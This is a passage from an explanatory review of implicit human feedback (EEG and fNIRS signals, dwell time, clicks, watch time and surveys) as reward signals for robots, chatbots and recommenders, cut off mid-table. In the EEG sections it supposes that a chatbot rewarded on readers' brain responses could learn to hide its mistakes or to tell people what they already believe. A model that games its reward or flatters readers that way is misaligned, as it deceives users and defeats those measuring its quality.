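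*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, but in a study of persuasion. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about the readings, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with them and 2.33 without. Across all conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the readings and 12 of 46 without.

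The chatbot received the readings along with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone, and the researchers removed both in the comparison conversations. The comparison therefore does not establish that the chatbot read people's feelings and used them. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the readings, with question marks in 68 percent of its replies, down from 92 percent. It may have persuaded people simply by sounding more certain.

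In a small preliminary test that addressed part of this problem, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the chatbot had both readings and instructions, in 15 percent when it had only the instructions, and in 3 percent when it had only the readings. So the readings affected its replies, but the test did not show whether they had to be accurate. Giving the chatbot a different person's readings would test that. Wei and colleagues treat the signals as ambiguous context, not as measurements of emotion.

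### How a brain response becomes a reward

Among signals from the body, the best candidate for a reward in training AI models is the error-related potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity when a person makes or sees an error. Electroencephalography (EEG) records this activity through electrodes on the scalp. The response is much smaller than the background activity, so it shows up clearly only in an average of many recordings. Software can estimate whether a single recording contains it, but makes many mistakes.

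Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used it as follows:

1. People watch a robot whose goal they know. Sometimes it does the wrong thing, which evokes the response within a fraction of a second.
2. Researchers filter the EEG and cut out the stretch that follows each action.
3. They train a decoder to tell stretches that follow errors from the rest. To test it on a new person, they train it on the other eleven people's data.
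4. For each new stretch, the decoder gives a probability p that the person saw an error.
5. The robot's reward for that step is the ordinary task reward plus α × (0.5 − p), where the weight α sets how much the brain signal counts.

With α = 0.3, a probable error (p = 0.8) lowers the robot's reward by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and a probably correct action (p = 0.1) raises it by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. When the decoder's output is p = 0.5, meaning an error is as likely as not, the reward doesn't change.

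Training a robot can take too long for a person to watch in full. Kim's robot took 250,000 steps, or 69 hours at one step a second. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) therefore used decoded brain responses to estimate a reward function. This function then helped guide a robot's learning, much as a reward model stands in for human raters. Three people gave feedback through EEG and three through a keyboard, too few to compare the two methods.

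### Robots trained on error signals

An earlier experiment, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down among obstacles. When the arm was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, it never succeeded in the last third of training. It succeeded 39 percent of the time with the brain signal added, and 54 percent with a hand-designed reward for following a good path. Most of the brain-signal decoders were 70 to 90 percent accurate, and the arm learned even from less accurate ones.

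That tolerance makes sense because a robot repeats similar actions thousands of times. If a decoder is right 70 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 15 readings is right 95 percent of the time. A chatbot answer may have only one reader, so there may be no other readings to correct a mistake.

In the later experiment, Kim, Shin and Jang varied the weight:

| Weight on the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Standard deviation |
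|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

The team argues that a moderate weight helps, while a large one amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the robot too cautious. This is plausible, and the robot did collide least often at a weight of 0.5. But the standard deviations are larger than any difference between success rates. It would take about 60 independent runs at each setting for the gap between success rates of 0.22 and 0.37 to reach twice its standard error.

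A follow-up with the brain signal weighted at α = 0.3 gives better evidence that the signal helps. The robot was trained five times with each of the twelve people's decoders, and in nearly all cases it learned faster than without the signal. The best weight remains uncertain. The largest weight tried in the earlier experiment, 0.7, worked best, but that experiment used a slightly different reward formula (1 − p).

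A more serious problem is that none of the twelve people watched these simulated robots. Both experiments replayed EEG from an older study, in which people had watched a different robot. The papers describe the recordings as aligned in time with the simulation, but they don't explain how the software chose the recording to play after each action. If it played an "error" recording whenever the simulated robot made a mistake, the simulator determined which actions counted as mistakes, and the EEG only added realistic noise to that signal. That would still be a useful test of how much noise a robot can tolerate, but it wouldn't show that a robot can learn what a live observer thinks.

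### Measuring blood flow instead

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead to track blood oxygen, which changes when the brain tissue underneath becomes more active. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but the oxygen change lags behind the brain activity by 5 to 7 seconds. In that time, someone reading at 240 words a minute reads another 20 to 28 words.

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They then used classifiers to estimate from the recordings how well the robot or game character was doing. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

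| Who the classifier was tested on | Good or bad play | Good, bad or worst play |
|---|---|---|
| The one person it had trained on | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| The group of people it had trained on | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| A new person | 0.44 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| A new person, after calibration on some of their data | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The classifiers did about as well as guessing on people they hadn't been trained on, and calibration helped only a little. Even the higher scores may be inflated. The classifiers worked on windows of 5 to 7 seconds that started every second or two, so neighboring windows shared most of their data. If the team put some neighbors in the training set and others in the test set, a classifier could score well by matching test windows to training windows from the same moment.

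The labels also came from the computer's record of play, not from viewers' opinions of it, so a viewer's enjoyment of watching the lander crash would count as evidence of bad play. The team has not yet trained an agent on these signals.

### Surprise, broken expectations and disapproval

When a cursor with one obvious target jumps away from it, the jump surprises people, breaks their expectation about the goal and earns their disapproval. A brain response to the jump could reflect any of these. In *The Processing of Unexpected Positive Response Outcomes in the Mediofrontal Cortex*, Ferdinand, Mecklinger and colleagues (2012) separated surprise from disapproval by giving people unexpectedly good or bad feedback. Both kinds evoked a closely related brain response. Other researchers find a stronger response to bad outcomes, so surprise may not fully explain the response.

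The difference matters for text because a good answer sometimes surprises the reader. Suppose a reader believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a chatbot correctly replies that it isn't. If the reader's brain responds to the broken expectation, a reward based on that response would penalize the correction and train the chatbot to tell people what they already believe.

In *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, Gherman and Zander (2025) tested approval more directly. Thirteen people read statements one word at a time, and the last word determined whether the statement fitted their moral views. A decoder using their EEG distinguished morally charged last words from neutral ones with 76 percent accuracy on held-out data, but it could not distinguish agreement from disagreement (52 percent accuracy, with chance at about 50).

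Even the 76 percent may have little to do with morality, because the decoder may have learned to detect the end of a sentence. The charged words always came last, after a half-second pause, while the neutral ones (such as "should" and "fact") came from elsewhere in the statements.

In a second task, people read true statements and false ones, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy." The decoder distinguished wrong last words from right ones with 62 percent accuracy. The wrong words were also unexpected, and brain responses to words grow with surprisal, which a language model can calculate from text alone.

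A decoder trained on brain responses to cursor movements doesn't seem to transfer to language. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, 2026) recorded EEG from two people as they watched a cursor jump toward or away from a target. A decoder trained on these recordings reached 67 and 64 percent accuracy. The team then applied it while the same people heard an AI complete sentences in expected or unexpected ways. Its output fluctuated throughout, with no clear response to the important words. The team suggests that a cursor jumping the wrong way and an unexpected word may not be the same kind of error.

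Decoding of mental workload transferred somewhat better. A decoder trained on subtraction problems estimated rising workload in two other people as an AI gave them harder words to spell, though the trend was significant for only one person.

### Errors that readers miss

AI systems sometimes state false things fluently, which researchers call hallucination. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded EEG from 27 people who looked at a picture, read an AI-written description of it word by word, and judged whether the two matched. When people noticed a hallucination, the best decoder could often detect it from their EEG. Given the recordings for one hallucinated word and one correct word, it picked out the hallucinated word 94 percent of the time for people whose data it had trained on and 86 percent for new people, where chance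 is 50 percent.

For hallucinations that people missed, the figure fell to between 49 and 53 percent. People missed relatively few, so the decoders had less data to learn from and could have failed to pick up a weak signal. But the averaged brain responses to missed hallucinations did not differ significantly from those to correct words either. The results give no evidence that the brain detects hallucinations that the reader misses.

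The task probably also contributed to the high accuracy for noticed errors. Participants had just seen the picture and were looking for a mismatch, so the critical word told them which button to press. Zhu and colleagues point out that words relevant to a reader's task generally evoke larger responses, and someone casually reading about mortgages isn't looking for one wrong word.

### Decoding satisfaction

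In two studies from 2026, researchers tried to decode satisfaction itself rather than responses to errors. For *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs*, Park, Mansour and colleagues (2026) had 30 people read AI-written answers for 12 seconds each and rate them from 1 to 5. This is much closer to ordinary chatbot use than reading isolated words. Slow brain waves over the sides of the head were stronger when people read answers they found very satisfying than when they read very unsatisfying ones, with an effect size of about 0.47. If the differences follow a normal curve, about 68 percent of people would show this pattern in their own averages, so a recording from one person reading one answer would be weak evidence of whether that person was satisfied.

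Their classifier nevertheless separated very satisfying from very unsatisfying answers with 81 percent accuracy. The training and test data included recordings from the same people, so this figure doesn't show how well the classifier would work on new readers. Every participant also read the same 50 answers, so the classifier had usually been trained on recordings of other people reading the test answers. If good and bad answers differed in length or layout, people's eye movements would differ too, and eye movements affect EEG recordings. A fair test would use new people and new answers, and would include the middling ratings that this one left out.

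Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used EEG to detect when people were dissatisfied with AI-generated images and replace those images. Ten people rated images as satisfactory or not, and the best decoder was right 81 percent of the time, after the team excluded images that people rated differently on a second look. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the system made a new image. The share of satisfactory images from GPT-4o rose from 65 to 92 percent.

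That comparison is with the first image, so it also includes the benefit of trying again. The study did not compare the method with a system that retries without EEG. If every attempt had a 65 percent chance of success, a person with a "try again" button would get a satisfactory image within two attempts 88 percent of the time, and within three 96 percent. The method could still be valuable for the people the team wants to help, who cannot speak or press a button, but all ten participants were healthy.

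### Judging a long answer

Error signals are hardest to use on ordinary prose. Decoding them requires knowing when the possible error appeared, which is easy when a cursor jumps or a word flashes on screen alone. Gherman and Zander showed most words for at least 800 milliseconds, and at that pace a 150-word answer would take two minutes or more. In normal reading, an eye tracker could mark when each fixation begins, but people start processing words before they look directly at them, and the responses to neighboring words overlap.

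False alarms would also far outnumber correctly flagged errors. Suppose one word in a 150-word answer is wrong, and a decoder identifies both wrong and correct words with 62 percent accuracy. It would flag about 57 of the 149 correct words, so a flagged word would have about a 1 percent chance of being the wrong one. At 90 percent accuracy, the chance would be about 6 percent. Many faults, such as a missing warning or advice that doesn't suit the reader, have no single word to flag.

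Even if a decoder could detect every error that readers noticed, using it as a reward would be risky. It would penalize a chatbot only for the mistakes readers catch, so the chatbot could raise its score by making its mistakes harder to notice.

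## What search and recommendation logs show about dwell time

A website can calculate dwell time from two timestamps. Dwell time gives some indication of what people find useful, mostly when a company compares visits to similar material by people with similar tasks. A single cutoff for everyone, such as treating any visit of at least 30 seconds as satisfactory, works poorly. Video platforms have developed better corrections, but they mostly test whether these corrections predict or increase viewing, which doesn't show whether viewers are getting what they want.

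### Reading time and ratings

An early study of dwell time, *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* (Morita and Shinoda, 1994), followed eight people for six weeks as they read messages on USENET, a network of internet discussion groups. Oard and Kim (2001), in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, report that reading time correlated strongly with the ratings the readers gave. In a simulation, a filter that treated every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant did better than one that used the messages people had rated as relevant. Konstan and colleagues repeated the study in 1997 with volunteers using modified software, and found that recommendations based on reading time could be nearly as accurate as those based on ratings.

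Dwell time was probably an unusually good measure of interest on USENET. The messages were all of one kind, people were mostly browsing, and they could leave a dull message immediately, so staying on a message was close to choosing to read it.

In *Implicit Interest Indicators* (2001), Claypool, Le and colleagues studied browsing on the open web. They built a browser that asked users to rate each page as they left it, and over 80 people used it on more than 2,500 pages. Time on the page and amount of scrolling correlated strongly with the ratings, but the number of mouse clicks did not. In their slides *Curious Browsers* (2003), Brown and Claypool give median times ranging from about 13 seconds at one end of the five-point rating scale to 27 at the other.

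The slides also report that time and scrolling each predicted ratings with about 70 percent accuracy, but they count a prediction as wrong only if it misses by more than two points. By that measure, always guessing 3 would be 100 percent accurate. If the intended cutoff was two points or more, always guessing 3 would still have been right 66 percent of the time. In a second experiment, with about 80 people and 1,000 pages, time on the page was no longer a significant predictor.

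Oard and Kim also describe an experiment from 2000 in which people read journal articles. People spent longer reading relevant abstracts than readers in earlier studies had spent on relevant USENET messages, so the 20-second cutoff did not apply to abstracts. Every article that people printed was relevant, including many they had read only briefly.

### The 30-second rule

Search companies wanted dwell time for a different purpose, which was to judge whether a click was good. People often click on a result because its title is misleading, so a company that counts every click as a success will promote misleading titles. Someone who lands on a useless page usually comes back quickly, so a long stay should indicate a good click.

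Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, tested whether search activity correlates with satisfaction, using ratings that searchers gave through a browser plugin. Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, report that the 2005 study found a strong correlation and is the source of the usual convention that a click counts as satisfied if the searcher stays on the page for at least 30 seconds.

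Kim and colleagues then showed that dwell time alone is a weak measure of searcher satisfaction. They took clicks from ten days of a commercial search engine's logs and had judges estimate whether each searcher was satisfied. The final dataset had 1,602 clicks labeled satisfied and 1,602 labeled dissatisfied, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
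|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Topic, type of query, reading level and other facts about the query | 73.7% |
| Both of the above | 74.2% |
| Both, plus features based on typical dwell times for similar clicks | 80.7% |

Adding raw dwell time to the facts about the page and query made no significant difference, much as eye movements added little to the text when models predicted reading comprehension. The larger gain came from comparing a visit with what was normal for such pages. (Part of that gain may not come from the visit at all, since some of the new features describe only the page.)

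Two of their clicks show why a fixed cutoff fails. The 30-second rule counts someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" as satisfied because they spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, but the judges said they were dissatisfied. It counts someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm as dissatisfied, although they were satisfied in 19 seconds.

To find better cutoffs, the team fitted separate curves to the dwell times of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks and looked for the point where a satisfied click became more likely than a dissatisfied one. That point was about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderately difficult ones and more than 200 for difficult ones. Dissatisfied visits to moderately difficult pages most often lasted around 30 seconds.

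These cutoffs should not replace the 30-second rule either, because they assume that half of all clicks are dissatisfied. In the original sample, judges considered 82.8 percent of clicks satisfied, or 4.8 satisfied clicks for every dissatisfied one. A 160-second visit, which is at the cutoff, is equally common among satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, so in ordinary traffic it still has about an 83 percent chance of being satisfied. Dissatisfaction is the better guess only for shorter visits whose length is more than 4.8 times as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones.

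The team's method for drawing the curves was also partly circular. The team used 91,000 clicks that no judge had seen, and counted a click as a sign of dissatisfaction if the person then reworded the search. The software recognized rewording partly by how little time had passed between the two searches. A short gap between searches also means a short visit to the page in between, so some of the link between short visits and dissatisfaction came from the method itself. The accuracy figures in the table don't have this problem, because they come from the clicks that people judged.

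### Following seven people for fourteen weeks

Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, had readers rate pages themselves, whereas Kim's judges had guessed at what strangers thought. The researchers gave seven PhD students laptops that logged everything they did for fourteen weeks. Each week the students went through pages they had visited, named the task each page belonged to (such as "dissertation", "shopping" or "purchase mandolin"), and rated how useful it had been for that task on a seven-point scale. They rated 4,845 pages in all.

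Only one of the seven students spent significantly longer on more useful pages. For five of them, dwell time differed significantly between tasks. One student read news pages for longer than shopping pages, and another read news pages for longer than job advertisements. The students also differed from each other. One stayed longer than everyone else at every level of usefulness, and another left sooner.

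Kelly and Belkin studied only seven students and don't claim that they represent anyone else. The study was also a weak test for some of them. The student who rated the most pages gave nearly all of them similar scores (a standard deviation of 0.8 points), so there was little difference in usefulness for dwell time to reflect. But another student's ratings varied much more, and dwell time still had no significant relation to them across about 430 pages with usable times. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong link that holds for everyone, but weaker evidence against a small one.

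Most visits lasted less than ten seconds, but every student's average rating was between 4.6 and 6.1 out of 7. Many useful pages must have been open for only a few seconds, and a 30-second rule would have counted those visits as failures.

The logging software on the study's laptops kept crashing, so the researchers tried to fill the gaps with times from a proxy server, which recorded only page requests. In the 2,776 cases that had both times, the correlation between them was 0.013, or practically zero. A search engine's logs have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues measured a visit as the time from a click to the next click or search that the engine recorded, whatever the person did in between. Their companion paper, *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (2014), compares such estimates with times recorded on the user's device. A chatbot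 company can measure reading time better, because it runs the page on which people read the answer and can at least record whether the window was active.

Later researchers tried to adapt the rule to the task and the person. White and Kelly (2006) tested cutoffs tailored to each, and *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* reports that tailoring them to the task improved search results. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that satisfied searchers behave differently from one another, and that models for individuals or groups predicted satisfaction better than one model for everybody. Both approaches need more information than a single visit provides.

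### Success without a click

A search can also succeed without a click, which leaves no dwell time to measure. If someone searches for the tallest mountain in New York and the answer appears in the text under the first link, they have no reason to click. Search researchers call this good abandonment. It looks the same in the log as giving up, so a system that treats clicks as success will learn to leave the answer off the results page.

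A chatbot answer is close to the extreme case because the whole answer is already on the screen. Three seconds are enough to read a boiling point but not a 600-word explanation. A developer can adjust dwell time for the answer's length, but that doesn't distinguish someone who leaves a 150-word answer after ten seconds because the first sentence answered the question from someone who leaves just as quickly because the answer was clearly about the wrong country.

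### Clicks as votes and clicks as comparisons

Clicks have the same problem as dwell time when a company counts them as votes, but they work better as comparisons between results. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more.

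That could mean that Google usually put the better result first. So the team secretly swapped the top two results for some students, and had judges decide which looked more relevant. The table counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the two.

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
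| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Students clicked on the first result 34 times out of 36 when the judges preferred it, and 15 times out of 24 when the judges preferred the second. So relevance affected clicks, but students also trusted the search engine's order. These are small numbers, from 11 students. The team found a second bias by showing other students the results in reverse order. When the list as a whole was worse, students clicked on less relevant results, so a click is weaker evidence of relevance on a bad page of results than on a good one.

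The team's solution was to compare the result a person clicked with the results they had skipped above it. Someone who clicks on the third result but not the first two has probably seen those two, because people read mostly from the top. In the eye-tracking data, people who clicked on the third result had looked at the second 83 percent of the time and the first 74 percent, but at the fourth only 48 percent. The click therefore suggests that the third result looked better to them than the first two, but it isn't reliable evidence about the fourth.

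These comparisons agreed with the judges 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance and 90 percent for agreement between two judges. They were about as accurate when the order was swapped (80 percent) or reversed (83 percent). The method cancels much of the effect of people's trust in high positions because it learns only from people who went against that trust. But every comparison ranks a lower result above a higher one, so a system trained only on these comparisons could satisfy all of them by reversing each list.

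Kim and colleagues describe a related finding by Radlinski's group, which tested ways to compare two search engines. Mixing both engines' results in one list and seeing which engine's results people clicked on was more accurate than comparing how often each engine's users gave up or reworded their searches.

Dwell time on a single chatbot answer involves no such comparison, so it is the kind of absolute measurement that Joachims and colleagues warn against. A developer could get a comparison by showing two answers side by side, but would have to vary which one comes first.

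### Treating behavior as confidence

Recommender systems face a further difficulty, which is that their logs contain almost no dislikes. If someone has never watched a television show, they may hate it or may never have heard of it. Yifan Hu, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky proposed an influential solution in 2008, which separates what a person seems to prefer from how sure the system should be. Let r be the amount that a person has watched a show, where 1 is one full viewing. Then

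preference p = 1 if r > 0, and 0 if r = 0

confidence c = 1 + α × r

The system makes a prediction q for every person and show, and training minimizes the sum of

c × (p − q)²

plus a penalty that keeps the model simple. The constant α sets how quickly confidence grows, and 40 worked well in their tests. A show that someone has never watched then counts as a "no" with a confidence of 1. One full viewing counts as a "yes" with a confidence of 41, and five viewings as a "yes" with a confidence of 201. If the system predicts 0.5 for all three, its errors cost 0.25, 10.25 and 50.25, so training concentrates on shows that people have really watched. More viewing never makes the "yes" any stronger. It only makes it more costly for the system to disagree.

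This is a more careful use of dwell time than treating it as a score, but it still counts any viewing as a sign that the person likes the show. If someone gives up on an hour-long show after five minutes, r is about 0.08 and the confidence is 4.3, so the system assigns more confidence to their liking this show than to their disliking one they never started. A television can also stay on when nobody is choosing what to watch, so Hu's team gave less weight to shows that followed another on the same channel.

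The formula does not transfer directly to chatbots. People spend some time on nearly every answer they receive, so nearly every answer would count as a "yes". It makes more sense for weighting explicit choices between two answers, where p comes from the choice.

### Correcting for exposure

People can only click on results they see, so raw click counts are higher for results that more people see. The usual correction, inverse propensity weighting, divides each click by the probability that the person saw the result. Suppose 90 percent of people see the first result and 27 percent of all people click on it, while 20 percent see the fifth and 10 percent of all people click on it. The first result gets 2.7 times as many clicks, but among people who saw each result, the click rate is 0.27 / 0.9 = 30 percent for the first and 0.10 / 0.2 = 50 percent for the fifth.

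The company has to know those probabilities, which it can estimate by occasionally shuffling the order. The correction is noisy for rarely seen items, since one accidental click on a result that 2 percent of people see counts as 50 clicks. It also doesn't correct for the trust in top-ranked results that Joachims and colleagues found. Their students looked at the first two results about equally often, so dividing by the chance of being seen would have barely changed how the two results' click counts compared.

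The same correction could apply to the paragraphs of a long chatbot answer. Fewer people reach the last paragraph than the first, so its total dwell time will be lower even if everyone who reads it finds it the most useful part.

### Nine seconds of ten, or fifteen of sixty

Short-video apps such as TikTok play one clip after another, so people rarely click on anything and the apps rely heavily on watch time. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) defines the best-known problem, duration bias. Longer videos allow longer watch times, so a model trained on raw seconds may favor them too much. The paper also notes that quick skips, partial views, completions and replays are distinct behaviors, which a single average doesn't show.

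Suppose someone watches 9 seconds of a 10-second clip and 15 seconds of a 60-second clip. Which clip they appear to have liked more depends on the measure. For the last row, suppose also that 65 percent of viewers watch the short clip for longer than 9 seconds and 80 percent leave the long clip by the 15th second.

| Measure | 10-second clip | 60-second clip | Apparent favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
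| Seconds watched | 9 | 15 | Long clip |
| Share of the clip watched | 90% | 25% | Short clip |
| Share of the clip's viewers who watched no longer | 35% | 80% | Long clip |

The share watched overcorrects in favor of short clips, because finishing a 10-second clip takes little patience. The last measure depends on how other viewers behaved. It would have favored the short clip if most of them had skipped that clip after two seconds and watched half of the long one.

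*Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) describes two other corrections. D2Q groups videos by length and models watch time separately in each group. CWM treats the end of a video as cutting the viewer off. Someone who finishes a 10-second clip might have watched for 30 seconds if the clip had been longer, so CWM tries to estimate that longer time. It doesn't need to do this for someone who leaves a 60-second clip after 15 seconds, because they have shown where their interest ended. The paper objects that CWM ignores replays, which can make watch time longer than the clip itself.

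*Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, combines the measure in the last row of the table with a second one, which compares the viewing with the same person's viewings of other clips of similar length. The method converts each percentile to a position on a normal curve, adds the two positions and divides by √2. If 15 seconds is at the 80th percentile among the clip's viewers and the 60th among this person's viewings of clips of similar length, the positions are 0.84 and 0.25. The combined position is 0.77, which is the 78th percentile.

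Ranking people only against others who watched the same clip gives every clip an average rank of 50 percent, whether nearly everyone loved it or nearly everyone left. This removes the effect of length, but also any difference in quality that viewers agree on. The second comparison is important because it restores some of that difference by comparing clips within one person's viewing.

### Two meanings of bias

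Liu and colleagues want to recover "genuine" preference, but they test their method mainly by converting its predictions back into seconds and comparing them with observed watch time. On a public dataset, its average error was 18.1 seconds, compared with 21.5 for a model trained on raw seconds and 45.9 for one trained on the share of each video watched. The method therefore predicts watch time well, but this test can't show which measure best reflects what people like, because it relies on the same watch time that the researchers call distorted. In live tests, they tracked engagement, such as watch time and how often people finished or skipped videos.

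Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *DADF*, a paper from the video company Kuaishou, use "debiasing" in a different sense. They found that a watch-time model tended to overestimate the length of viewings that turned out short and underestimate those that turned out long, even among videos of similar length. Some of this error is unavoidable because the model can't predict interruptions such as phone calls, so it will overestimate the viewings they cut short. Yang and colleagues correct the part of the error that is predictable from information available before the viewing starts. They say that they are not estimating interest free of the effect of video length.

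In three live tests, their correction increased engagement, raising the average time spent per device by 0.65, 0.24 and 0.20 percent, and Kuaishou then applied it to all traffic. Researchers can learn whether viewers were glad of the extra minutes by surveying them or by changing what a platform optimizes.

### When nobody asked the user

More data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people an answer, and 700 leave after about 40 seconds without asking anything else. The log would be the same whether 600 of them were satisfied and 100 gave up, or 400 were satisfied and 300 gave up. A million more visits would give a more precise estimate of how many people leave, but wouldn't help separate the satisfied people from those who gave up.

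The developer could ask a random sample of the 700, and 400 replies would easily distinguish 86 percent satisfied from 57 percent if everyone were equally likely to reply. But people who have given up may not bother. If 30 percent of satisfied people reply and only 10 percent of the others do, the 57 percent case produces 120 satisfied replies and 30 dissatisfied ones, so satisfaction looks like 80 percent. Kelly and Belkin largely avoided this problem by letting the students keep the laptops and holding weekly sessions where they rated what they had read. This is why the study had only seven students.

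## Field experiments and surveys on optimizing for behavior

Some researchers and companies have changed what a recommender optimizes and surveyed users about the results. Training a recommender to increase a behavior usually works, but users' stated opinions of the recommendations change much less, and sometimes for the worse. Surveys also have serious problems, and several platforms now combine survey and behavioral data by training models to predict survey answers from behavior.

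### Two ways to recommend a film

Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, ran an experiment on MovieLens, a website that recommends films. They randomly assigned each of 1,508 users to one of six recommenders and followed them for a month. Two recommenders used the same kind of algorithm, but one was trained to predict how many stars a user would give a film and the other to predict whether the user would take a "positive action", which meant clicking on the film for details, adding it to a wishlist or rating it at least four stars. Negative actions were lower ratings and clicks on "not interested".

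| Measure | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Front page views per user | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Views of further pages of films per user | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

Every difference except the one in satisfaction was statistically significant. Positive actions doubled with the recommender trained on actions, as its designers intended. But negative actions grew faster, so the ratio of front page views with a positive action to those with a negative action fell from 3.7 to 2.8.

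The extra browsing is also an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. Among users with otherwise similar activity, those who looked through more pages of films were less satisfied. Some were probably still looking for something to watch. A company that used page views to measure engagement would have counted a 74 percent increase in this browsing as a success.

Satisfaction may have changed without the experiment detecting it. Each survey question got only about 60 answers per recommender, so the team would probably have missed any difference smaller than half a standard deviation. The experiment also didn't test implicit signals alone, because the positive actions included high ratings.

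A third recommender combined the two predictions and adjusted their weights as users reacted. It kept the increase in front page views without significantly increasing browsing of further pages, but negative actions were almost as common as with the recommender trained on actions alone. The team also trained a recommender to make users return within a week. It didn't bring them back more often, and its average satisfaction score was the lowest of the six (2.62), although that difference was not significant.

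### What Twitter users said about their timelines

Ranking political posts by engagement could do more damage than a poor film recommendation. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter, now called X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

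In February 2023, the team recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of them. For comparison, they collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

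| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

If the answers followed a normal curve, people would prefer a random tweet from the algorithm to a random recent one about 52 percent of the time. For political tweets, the figure would be 45 percent.

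These differences are small next to the algorithm's effect on how much people use Twitter. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological timeline since 2016, and a study cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) found that they saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. Someone who looked only at usage would conclude that people strongly prefer the algorithm's choices, but they barely prefer them overall and like its political tweets less.

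Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about as common.

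This trade-off may be avoidable. When the team broke ties in favor of tweets without such hostility, the timeline became much less hostile and didn't show people more of their own side. The simulation also had only 20 tweets to choose from, far fewer than a platform could use, and about half were picked for engagement, so few of them may have been polite tweets from opponents.

### Dwelling on a post and sharing it

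Twitter's ranking mixed passive behavior, such as lingering, with deliberate acts, such as replying. In *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement*, Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) separated the two. They had 628 people scroll through an imitation social media feed of 120 posts, with the option to like or share each one. Most of the posts were news items, half true and half false.

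Other participants had rated each post on eight qualities, such as how true, surprising and provocative it seemed. The team combined these ratings into one score for credibility and another for sensationalism. They measured dwell time as how long a post was on screen, minus an estimate of the time people needed to click the buttons. The table shows the effect of raising one score by one standard deviation while the other stays the same.

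| Change in the post | Dwell time | Odds of liking or sharing |
|---|---|---|
| More sensational | +4% | −20% |
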